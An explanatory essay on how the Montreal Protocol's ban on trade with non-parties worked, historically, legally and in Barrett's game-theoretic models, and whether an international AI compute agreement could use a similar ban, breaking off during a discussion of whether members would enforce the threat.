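# The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, and whether AI compute agreements could use one

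## The free-rider problem in ozone protection and in AI compute

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which governments phase out chemicals that thin the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members, called parties, must ban trade in those chemicals with any state that has not joined. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a history from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls that threat a significant incentive to join. Every state has ratified the treaty, which is rare, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The treaty is relevant to whether states could agree on limits for the chips that train advanced AI systems, and what they would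 do about states that stayed out.

### How CFCs harm the ozone layer

CFCs were useful because they reacted with almost nothing. They were nonflammable, nontoxic and cheap to make. Manufacturers used them as coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, as propellant in aerosol cans, to form the bubbles in plastic foam, and as solvents to clean electronics, metal parts and clothes. In 1987, American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and the installed equipment that relied on them was worth more than $128 billion. A country that lost its supply of CFCs therefore stood to lose far more than the price of the chemical.

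The same inertness lets CFCs last long enough to reach the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two, and about 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). This ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, the band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and marine life.

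In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upward until they reach ultraviolet light strong enough to split them, which frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom. The chlorine is unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Halons, the chemicals in many fire extinguishers, do similar damage with bromine. According to the OECD study, a 1% loss of stratospheric ozone raises UV-B by 1–2%.

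The harm CFCs do does not depend on where they are released, because they last long enough in the lower atmosphere for winds to mix them around the whole globe before they reach the stratosphere. A tonne released in Norway does the same harm, to Norway and to everyone else, as a tonne released in Nigeria.

### Free riding and leakage

Economists call the ozone layer a public good because nobody can keep a country from benefiting from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Suppose there are *n* countries of equal size. Cutting one tonne of CFCs costs the country that cuts it *c*, and the resulting thicker ozone layer is worth *b* to each country. The world gains *nb* − *c*, but the country that made the cut gains only *b* − *c*. With 100 countries, a cost of $10 and a benefit of $1 per country (invented numbers), the world gains $90 and the country that made the cut loses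 $9. Whenever *b* is smaller than *c* but *nb* is larger, the cut benefits the world but leaves the country that makes it worse off. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from the ozone layer while others pay to protect it.

Not all countries behaved this way. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps on their own. This is consistent with the algebra, because a large country gets a larger share of the benefit and the first cuts are the cheapest. CFCs are easier to replace in deodorants than in refrigerators, for example. But *c* rises as cuts deepen, and American industry insisted at the time that the remaining uses had no workable substitutes. Unilateral action could reduce CFC use, but there was little reason to expect it to end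 CFC use entirely.

A group of willing countries that acts together faces a second problem, leakage, which is the movement of a restricted activity from members to non-members. If half the world stops making CFCs, people will still want refrigerators, so factories in the other half can expand to supply them, or a company can close a plant inside the group and open one outside. If CFCs were a local pollutant, members would at least get cleaner air, but a tonne of CFCs does the same harm wherever it is made, so they gain nothing from the move. Leakage also strengthens the incentive to free ride, because outsiders gain the factories as well as the benefits of ozone protection.

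The OECD study identifies two aims behind the Protocol's trade restrictions, universal participation and the prevention of industrial relocation. The first addresses free riding and the second addresses leakage. If members refuse to trade with non-members, staying out puts a country at a disadvantage, and a factory that moves to a non-member country loses its customers at home. The ban cannot stop non-members from making CFCs for themselves or for each other, so its effect depends on how much of the world market the members make up.

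### From Vienna to Montreal, and after

Governments took a long time to turn the science into a treaty with limits. UNEP sponsored a research plan in 1977, and negotiations over controls began in 1981. The United States wanted to restrict particular uses of CFCs, starting with the aerosols it had already given up, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. They still disagreed in March 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. This framework convention limited no chemicals, but it committed states to cooperate on research and set out how they could later add binding agreements, called protocols.

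Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. The thinned area soon became known as the ozone hole. The public was alarmed, and industry began to accept that controls were coming. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer of CFCs, announced that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

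The first version of the Protocol listed five CFCs and three halons as controlled substances. Parties were to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze halons. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and it capped both production and consumption so that neither producing nor importing regions would gain a commercial advantage. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances a head got ten extra years to comply. They are called Article 5 countries, after the article that grants the delay. The Protocol entered into force in 1989, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, later the Multilateral Fund, to pay those countries' extra costs of complying.

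Parties have since tightened the treaty many times, and they have two legal tools for doing so.

An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list. The consolidated treaty text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), makes adjustments binding on all parties, including those that did not vote for them, normally six months after formal notice and without ratification. Adjustments turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by the end of 1995 for developed countries.

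An amendment adds new chemicals or new articles and binds only the states that ratify it, so a state can belong to the Protocol and still be a non-party for some of the chemicals it covers. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 its London Amendment of 1990 and 72 its Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The 47 that had not ratified the London Amendment were non-parties for the chemicals it added, and the trade ban on those chemicals applied to them. Each amendment therefore gave the Protocol's members a new choice between joining and staying out. The most recent, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

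The ozone layer has begun a slow recovery. Drawing on a 2022 scientific assessment, WMO expects it to return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies hold. The hole can still be large in individual years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a release from a Colorado research institute, attributes that year's large hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

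### AI chips and compute

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes mostly from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Its report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) explains that governments take an interest in compute because it is physical and has "a narrow, specialized supply chain", whereas ideas and know-how leak easily.

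Nearly every step in making advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. A handful design the fastest chips, and the largest of them, Nvidia, is American. Nvidia's chips are made in other companies' factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that can print the finest patterns. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. The reasons for this concentration are much the same at each step. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and running one takes skill that builds up over years of production and can't be learned from blueprints alone. The most advanced machines also have so few buyers that a second maker would struggle to recover its development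 costs.

A compute agreement between states would set conditions on making, trading or using large amounts of compute, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to let inspectors into data centres. Free riding would threaten it for the same reason that it threatened ozone protection. Members would accept slower or more expensive AI development. If the limits did lower the chance of some disaster that crosses borders, non-members would be safer too, without having limited their own development. There could also be leakage, since a developer could train its model in a data centre in a non-member state. CNAS reports that some non-democratic states with loose regulation, capital and spare energy are already seeking to build data centres on the largest scale. It raises this as a danger to America's lead, but it would also be a problem for a compute agreement that left those states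 out.

The comparison with ozone is imperfect because a tonne of CFCs did a fixed amount of harm, while the harm a chip can do depends on what someone runs on it and changes as software improves. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that only just exceeded a limit would take an eighth as much compute two years later, so a compute agreement would have to revise its limits far more often than the ozone treaty has.

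The second difference is that a free rider has much more to gain in AI. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty saved money and perhaps won some factories, while one that stayed out of a compute agreement might hope to overtake its rivals in commercial or military AI.

### Two ways of shutting a state out

The ozone treaty bans trade with non-parties. UNEP's *Article 4*, which gives the current text, applies the ban to "any State not party to this Protocol". It names no country, and the ban stops applying to a state that joins and accepts the controls on the chemical in question. The ban succeeds completely when every state has done both.

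A named-country control is a trade restriction on a listed state that the state cannot lift by joining an agreement. American controls on advanced AI chips, which began in 2022 with China as the main target, are an example. According to CNAS, their purposes include keeping China from compute that could give it "meaningful military or strategic advantages". The aim is to exclude China, and no treaty exists that it could sign to end the controls.

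A state shut out by a non-party ban can join the agreement, do without the goods, or build its own industry, while a state targeted by a named-country control has only the last two options. According to CNAS, China, which faces such controls, has put close to $100 billion into making its own chips through a state fund. This doesn't prove that the controls caused the spending, since a government with China's ambitions might well have paid for a chip industry anyway.

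A non-party ban offers China a real choice only if China could accept the agreement behind it. Equal terms here means that every member has the same conditions of entry and the same standing in decisions, even where deadlines or payments differ. Under the ozone treaty, Article 5 countries got later deadlines and money, but their commitments were binding too. The Stimson Center's history describes this arrangement as "equal but differentiated responsibilities". If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, it needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Article 5 countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a timetable on the other. In a compute agreement, equal terms would give China the same rules and the same weight in votes as the United States, but would not require the two to own equal numbers of chips.

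The question is whether a compute agreement that shut out every non-member, and that China could join on equal terms, would bring more of the world's compute under common limits, with less leakage, than controls aimed at China by name. For those who mainly want to keep China behind, such an agreement would fail if China joined. For those who worry about what any country might do with large amounts of compute, much of the case for it depends on what the ozone trade ban achieved. The OECD study warns that separating the effect of the trade measures from everything else in the treaty is "not at all straightforward". The states that joined faced a threat to their trade, but many were also offered money and extra time, and substitutes for CFCs were getting cheaper.

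## What the Montreal Protocol forbids in trade with non-parties

Article 4 of the Protocol sets the trade rules, with separate paragraphs on chemicals such as CFCs, products that contain them, goods made with them, and the technology and finance a country would need to produce them. Governments have revised the article several times since 1987. The ban that states first faced was weaker than today's in some respects but more threatening in one.

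### Trade in the chemicals

The original text, which UNEP publishes alongside the current one, required every party to stop importing controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, by 1 January 1990. But an import ban hurts only countries that export, and in 1987 the main CFC producers were industrial countries that had taken part in the negotiations. A country with refrigerators but no CFC factory would be hurt if parties stopped selling to it.

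The 1987 text was surprisingly weak on exports. From 1 January 1993, it banned only Article 5 countries from exporting to non-parties. Industrial countries could continue to do so, restrained only by an accounting rule in Article 3.

Until 1 January 1993, a party could subtract all its exports when it calculated its consumption. Since then, it has not been able to subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 100 tonnes makes 130 tonnes and exports 30. If the 30 tonnes go to another party, its consumption is 100 tonnes, which is within the limit. If they go to a non-party, its consumption counts as 130 tonnes, although only 100 tonnes stayed at home. It can keep the foreign customer only by supplying its own users with 30 tonnes less, which gets harder each time the limit falls. The OECD study explains the rule as a way to get exporting countries to persuade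 their customers to join.

The treaty gives no reason for treating the two groups of countries differently. The most likely reason is that the accounting rule would have barely constrained Article 5 countries. Their cuts started ten years later, and until then their only limit was 0.3 kilograms per person, which many of them were far below. A producer in such a country could have sold to non-parties while the country stayed under its limit, so only an outright ban would have stopped it.

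At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties closed another gap by agreeing that nothing in the treaty allowed a country to raise production in order to export to non-parties, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the uneven export rule with a ban that applied to every party that ratified it. From 1 January 1993, these parties had to stop exporting the original CFCs and halons to non-parties. A ban on trade with non-parties in the chemicals that the amendment added followed in August 1993. By the end of July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified the amendment, and the 1987 rules, including the accounting rule, still applied to the rest.

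States that had joined the Protocol but not the amendment could still buy the original CFCs, as the parties confirmed at Copenhagen in 1992. Governments have since extended the ban to HCFCs (transitional substitutes for CFCs), starting in 2004, and later to HFCs.

### Products that contain CFCs

The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes any chemical inside a manufactured product. In 1989 the parties decided that CFCs in a drum or rail tank car count as a controlled substance, because somebody has to move them into another container or machine before using them. An aerosol can counts as a product because spraying it uses the chemical directly. A refrigerator also counts as a product. The import ban on chemicals therefore left a non-party free to make its own CFCs, seal them into refrigerators and sell the refrigerators to parties.

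Paragraph 3 dealt with this by requiring the parties to draw up a list of products. The list, which became Annex D, covers:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigeration, air-conditioning and heat pump equipment
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastic foam

Governments adopted the list in June 1991, and it took effect on 27 May 1992. Parties then had a year to stop importing these products from non-parties. People could still take their own household goods across a border.

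The list applied only to parties that did not object to it, and Singapore objected. By late 1992 it intended to accept most of the list, but not the parts on aerosols and on refrigeration equipment other than household refrigerators and freezers. The gap was narrow, but Singapore was a busy trading port, which made the gap convenient for traders.

The product ban also applied only to imports from non-parties. Article 4 did not stop a party from selling CFC refrigerators to a non-party, so a country that stayed out could still buy the appliances, but parties that had ratified the London Amendment could no longer sell it the CFCs to refill them.

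The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later. According to the OECD study, this was because the chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could have started, and by then the main producers had joined, so the ban would have taken more effort than it was worth.

### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

The most far-reaching threat in the 1987 text concerned goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them. Paragraph 4 gave the parties five years to decide whether they could feasibly ban or restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. These goods included circuit boards, which factories cleaned with CFC solvents, and the OECD study also lists flash-frozen food. To a country that depended on electronics exports, this threat mattered far more than its supply of coolant.

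The parties' technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense. Electronics made using CFCs as a solvent would contain no traces to detect. The panel concluded that the cost of finding such tiny amounts greatly outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer. The parties accepted this in Bangkok that November, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records their conclusion that a ban was not feasible "at this stage". They asked the panel to keep reviewing the question, so the power to impose a ban is still in the treaty. According to the OECD study, the parties are unlikely ever to use it.

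A threatened trade ban can work even if governments never impose it, and until November 1993 exporters could not be sure how the parties would decide. But a government had good reason to discount the threat if it doubted that customs officers could tell one circuit board from another.

A compute agreement would face the same difficulty. Customs officers can look for chips, but an AI model trained in a non-member's data centre carries no reliable trace of how much compute went into it, and neither does a report or piece of software produced with the model's help. If the ozone parties could not police solvent on a circuit board, members of a compute agreement would probably have to concentrate on the hardware.

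### Technology and subsidies

Paragraphs 5 and 6 were meant to make it harder for a country that couldn't buy CFCs to make its own. Paragraph 5 is the weakest provision in the article. In 1987 parties promised to "discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for producing and using controlled substances. In the current text, from UNEP, they undertake to do so "to the fullest practicable extent". Neither version bans these exports, so a company in a party country could legally sell a whole CFC factory to a non-party unless its own government intervened.

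Paragraph 6 is firmer and bars parties from providing new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports to non-parties of anything that would help them produce controlled substances. Exporters of large industrial plants often depend on this government support, so the rule probably made a factory more expensive to buy even where the sale stayed legal. Under paragraph 7, neither restriction applies to equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals or to work on substitutes, so a non-party could still get help to give up CFCs.

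These soft rules left a serious gap, because a country with a big enough home market could become self-sufficient and ignore the rest of Article 4. A ban on selling equipment to non-members would be much more effective for compute than it could have been for CFCs, because nobody can make leading-edge chips without machines from a handful of suppliers.

### The way out for a non-party that complies

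A state can avoid the ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that that state fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and if the state has submitted data to show this. Complying with Article 4 means that the non-party must apply the same trade ban to other non-parties. In 1987 the exemption covered only imports from the complying state. The parties later extended it to exports, which made sense once every party had to ban those too.

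Colombia got the exemption in November 1992. It was not yet a party, but it had sent in its data, and the parties found it in full compliance. The exemption ran from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the treaty entered into force for Colombia. At the same meeting, the parties offered provisional relief from the export ban to any other non-party that reported its compliance, with supporting data, by 31 March 1993. They would make a final decision at their next meeting.

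The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later cases. The parties applied paragraph 8 to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and to seven more states, including Kenya and Bolivia, in 2012. All the cases concerned the Beijing Amendment of 1999, and the states seem to have been slow to ratify it more than unwilling.

Under Paragraph 8, the ban depends on what a state does with the chemicals, so a government that dislikes the treaty, or that cannot join it, as Taiwan could not, may still be able to trade. Few states that could join would choose this route for long, because they would have to meet every limit without a vote on the limits, and developing countries would have to do so without access to the Multilateral Fund.

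### What the ban was for

Negotiators later disagreed about which of the ban's two aims had mattered more. Some put participation first, while others put preventing industrial migration first and saw participation as a side effect. The OECD study treats participation as the main aim and the measures against migration as a safeguard in case some states stayed out.

The rules give some support to both accounts. Import bans on chemicals and products discourage migration because they cut a relocated factory off from its old market. Export bans do little against migration, and if anything give a non-party a reason to build its own plant, so they make more sense as pressure to join. In 1987 the import bans applied to every party and the export ban to only some, which suggests that migration was the more urgent worry, although the difference may only reflect chemical exporters' reluctance to lose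 customers. The accounting rule suggests that participation mattered more, since its purpose, according to the OECD, was to recruit members. By 1990, when the parties made the export ban apply to every party, participation had become the main issue.

Article 4 could not have prevented migration by itself, because a producer could also have moved to an Article 5 country, which was inside the treaty and had ten extra years to comply. To reduce Article 5 countries' need for new factories, the parties let industrial countries exceed their own production limits, by 10% at first and later by 15%, to supply them. The parties also agreed in 1989 that the "basic domestic needs" for which Article 5 countries had extra time did not include making more CFC products for export.

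The OECD study found very few documented cases of producers relocating to escape the controls, and it attributes this to the treaty's wide membership, which the trade ban helped to bring about. That explanation is plausible, but the rarity of relocation is weak evidence that the ban worked. The big multinational producers had already made clear they were moving to substitutes, so they had little reason to build new factories for the controlled substances anywhere.

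### Whether the ban was legal under trade law

A party that admits a refrigerator from one country and turns away an identical one from another is doing what international trade law generally prohibits. The main rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The OECD study tests Article 4 against them, and three of the rules cause trouble:

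- GATT Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member to give the products of every other member the best treatment that it gives to anyone's.
- Article XI rules out import and export bans, with a few exceptions.
- Article XIII requires any restrictions that do exist to apply equally to all countries.

If the non-party belongs to the WTO, the Protocol's ban appears to breach all of them.

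The defence would come from Article XX, which lists general exceptions. One covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Another covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home, as the Protocol's parties do. Under any of the exceptions, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as disguised protectionism.

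Necessity is the harder of the two exceptions to meet. Trade panels had held that a measure is not necessary if the government could reasonably have used one that interfered less with trade. A complainant could have argued that money from the Multilateral Fund would have been enough. The parties could have replied that the ban rested on international scientific and economic assessments, that most of the world had agreed to it, and that it was only one part of a larger package. Paragraph 8 would also have helped them, because it lets non-parties trade if they comply with the Protocol's controls. As the OECD study points out, the discrimination therefore does not depend on treaty membership as such.

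The parties chose not to restrict goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Such a restriction would have been harder to defend, because it would have treated identical circuit boards differently depending on how a factory had cleaned them.

Nobody had brought a challenge by 1997, when the OECD study appeared, and the study does not predict who would have won. The absence of a case shows little about the law, because hardly anyone was left to bring one. Only 24 states were still outside the Protocol. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer. Many more states had not ratified the amendments, but they would have been challenging a treaty they belonged to. According to the WTO secretariat's chapter *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, the Protocol has been universally ratified since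 2009, and its first four amendments since 2014. Article 4 then had little application until the Kigali Amendment created a new set of non-parties.

A compute agreement could copy the part of this defence that rests on paragraph 8. A government whose controls name specific countries would need a different argument, most obviously the GATT's national security exception.

### Russia's default

Article 4 covers states outside the treaty, but in the mid-1990s the parties used a similar measure against Russia, which was a party. According to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996), a legal study of the case, the Soviet Union had joined in 1988 as an industrial country, with no extra time to comply and no claim on the Multilateral Fund. Russia took over its obligations and had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996. It had stayed within its limits until then mainly because its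 industry had collapsed.

Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. It later asked for up to five more years, financial help, and no new restrictions on its exports. It argued that the end of the Soviet Union was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from performing a treaty. It also complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help through the Fund, to which it owed more than $54 million.

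Its request went to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that examines cases of non-compliance and makes recommendations. Russia was hard to isolate because it was the only producer of controlled substances among the former communist countries of the region, and the main supplier to at least 20 of them. The treaty's technical panel warned that enforcing the treaty with a complete ban on Russian exports to these neighbours might expand the black market, or cause leakage by letting Tajikistan, a non-party with idle factories, take over Russia's customers.

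The parties compromised in Vienna in December 1995. Russia could keep exporting to industrial-country parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, if it made sure they did not resell the chemicals. The decision did not mention other customers. Werksman takes this to imply a ban on sales to other industrial countries, and finds the position on developing countries unclear. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia as suppliers, had wanted to shut it out of their markets altogether.

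The legal basis was a list of possible responses to non-compliance that the parties had adopted in 1992. The list includes assistance, formal cautions, and suspension of a member's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade. On Werksman's reading, the parties were treating Russia as a non-party for this one purpose. Russia objected that they had skipped the milder measures and chosen the harshest, and it demanded a vote. The parties adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway, on the secretariat's view that a single objection did not prevent consensus.

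The decision also recommended financial help, which came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that could support former communist countries. Only states that had ratified the London Amendment were eligible for its ozone funding. The first grant, of $8.6 million, was for replacing CFCs in aerosols. The GEF released the next instalment on condition that Russia answered the Implementation Committee's questions satisfactorily. Werksman expected the money to matter more to Russia than the vague limits on its trade.

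Russia was introducing export restrictions and licences by early 1996, and the OECD study reports that from July 1996 it exported only to Article 5 countries and members of the CIS. But Russia missed its deadline for ending production, and the study expected it to be in breach again in 1997. So in the short run the pressure affected Russia's exports more than its production.

Russia also stayed in the treaty, although it could have withdrawn after giving notice. Werksman thinks that Russia could have made enough CFCs for its own use. But as a non-party it would have lost potentially lucrative sales to developing countries, along with its trade with parties in products containing CFCs. It would also have risked the parties reviving a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. And its economy depended on the goodwill of the industrial countries that had pushed hardest for the Protocol.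 The non-party ban gave Russia a reason to stay, just as it gave other states a reason to join.

In 1997 the parties wrote part of this approach into the treaty. Under a new Article 4A, a party that is still making a chemical after its phase-out date, in breach of the treaty, must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it, except for destruction. The Protocol did not limit trade in recycled chemicals, and smugglers had been passing off new CFCs as used or recycled. The parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to license its imports and exports, so they were not ready to treat members as outsiders routinely.

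The OECD study estimates the illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU could legally produce that year. A ban on trade with non-parties does not stop smugglers from hiding CFCs among lawful shipments between parties. The parties responded by requiring each party to license its imports and exports of controlled substances, starting in 2000 at the earliest.

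## How a threatened trade ban can bring every state into a treaty

As more states joined the Montreal Protocol, outsiders had fewer states left to trade with. The economist Scott Barrett built a theory on this effect in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may get every state to help supply a global public good, as long as the treaty has a minimum participation clause, which means it takes effect only after a set number of states has joined. If the threat works, every state joins and no trade is lost.

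### Ten equal states

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a version of the theory that is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are ten equal states. Cutting emissions costs a state 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Trade between any two states is worth 1 to each of them. (These numbers are invented.)

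Without a trade ban, a state that cuts emissions spends 5 and gets back 1, so it loses 4 whatever the others do. No state joins, and each has only its trade with the other nine, worth 9. If all ten cut, each would get 10 from the cuts, pay 5 and keep its 9 of trade, for a total of 14. Every state would be better off, but any one of them could raise its payoff to 18 by leaving while the others kept cutting.

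Now suppose that the members of a treaty cut emissions and trade only with each other. Let *k* be the number of other states that have joined. A state that joins gets *k* + 1 from the cuts and *k* from trade, and pays 5, for a total of 2*k* − 4. A state that stays out gets *k* from the cuts and 9 − *k* from trade with other outsiders, for a total of 9 whatever the value of *k*. The payoff from joining minus the payoff from staying out is therefore 2*k* − 13.

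| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

Joining leaves a state worse off by 1 when six others are members but better off by 1 when seven are, and the advantage grows as more states join. Seven members is therefore the tipping point, after which the remaining three states also want to join. The two stable outcomes are no membership, where each state gets 9, and full membership, where each gets 14.

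The general formula shows what moves the tipping point. Let *n* be the number of states, *c* the cost of cutting, *b* the benefit of one state's cut to each state, and *t* the value of trade with one partner. A state does better by joining when the number of other members is greater than

(*n* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/2*t*

The first term is half the number of other states. A state that joins gains the members as trading partners and loses the non-members, so it breaks even on trade when half of the others are members. The second term is the number of extra members it needs to make up for the net cost of cutting. In the example, the two terms are 4.5 and 2, for a total of 6.5. If trade with each partner were worth 2, six other members would be enough, and if it were worth 0.5, all nine would have to be members.

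In this model, by contrast, a named-country control gives its target no reason to cut emissions. If nine states refuse to trade with the tenth whatever it does, the tenth loses 9, but cutting emissions would still cost it 5 and return 1.

### The risk of moving first

Every state is better off if all of them join, but that outcome is hard to reach when none has joined yet. The first state to join gets −4 instead of 9. Even if a state thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not, it expects 4.5 other members, and joining would leave it 4 worse off on average. Barrett and Dannenberg show that whenever outsiders can retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a state with those expectations is safer outside.

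They contrast this with the climate club proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, whose members would put tariffs on imports from outsiders. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders had agreed in advance not to retaliate, which makes joining more attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find such a promise credible, since a country holds back from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to do the same.

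With a minimum participation clause, a state that signs early can't end up worse off than it would have been with no treaty. Suppose the treaty in the example takes effect when eight states have joined. If only seven sign, none of them has to cut emissions or give up any trade, and each still gets 9. If eight sign, each gets at least 10. The other two then lose eight of their nine trading partners, and each gains 3 by joining even if the other does not. Barrett and Dannenberg would let the treaty take effect at the tipping point, which is seven here. That also works if the last three states join quickly, but until they do, the seven members get only 8 each.

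The clause does much less without the ban. Eight members would get 12 each, while the two outsiders would benefit from the cuts, keep all their trade and get 17 each, so every state would want to be one of the two. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, had a threshold for taking effect but no trade penalty for outsiders. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, making its limits depend on other countries' ratification did little to change anyone's behaviour.

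The Montreal Protocol had both a ban on trade with non-parties and a participation threshold. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. A threshold based on consumption makes more sense than a count of states when some markets are much larger than others. Barrett and Dannenberg say that the threshold was set with the tipping point in mind. But Barrett published his model ten years after the treaty, so although the threshold fits the theory, the negotiators may not have been following it.

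### Unequal states, and money

Real states differ in how much they would lose from a ban, and some need to be paid to join. In the example, a payment of 4 to each state that joins cancels the net cost of cutting. Joining then beats staying out by 2*k* − 9, so the tipping point falls to five other members. Ten equal states could not fund these payments themselves, because each would have to pay in as much as it received. The payments work only if a richer group pays a poorer one, as with the Multilateral Fund.

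Payments create their own free-rider problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that payments alone do almost nothing for a treaty that its own parties must enforce. On his account, the ozone fund mainly changed the problem facing the parties. They had been trying to get rich countries to cut their own emissions, and now they also had to get those countries to pay for cuts elsewhere.

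A ban greatly reduces the payment needed to bring in a reluctant state. Suppose that nine states have joined, and the tenth is self-reliant and values trade with each partner at only 0.4. Joining would bring it 3.6 in trade, which is less than the net cost of 4, so it stays out even though it has nobody left to trade with. It would join for any payment above 0.4, whereas without the ban it would need more than 4. The other nine could easily afford the smaller payment, since each gains 2 when the tenth joins (1 from its cut and 1 from renewed trade). But the tenth state can work this out too, so it might hold out for much more than 0.4.

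Among the countries that hesitated over the ozone treaty, China and India, with their large home markets, came closest to being self-reliant in this way. A country that builds up its own AI chip industry also grows more self-reliant, so a ban on chip sales could become less effective the longer it lasts.

Other states may have no interest in the public good. If a state in the example gets nothing from anyone's cuts, but values trade as the others do, its payoff is 9 when there is no treaty. Once the other nine have joined, its payoff is 0 outside the treaty and 4 inside, so it joins and ends up 5 worse off than with no treaty. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable against free riders but not against states like this one. In his view, the payments in the Montreal Protocol helped to make its threat "fair". A government that thinks the dangers of advanced AI are exaggerated would see a compute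 agreement as this state sees the treaty, and would probably expect to be paid for joining.

The effect of threatening an embargo is less clear when states differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different damage from emissions. For some parameter values, the threat stabilises a global agreement that would otherwise be unstable. For others, it is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

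### When members would carry out the threat

So far the example has assumed that members would carry out the threat to stop trading with an outsider. But each member loses 1 by doing so, and gains nothing if the outsider still stays out. Members would be tempted to keep trading, and an outsider that expected this would have no reason to join.

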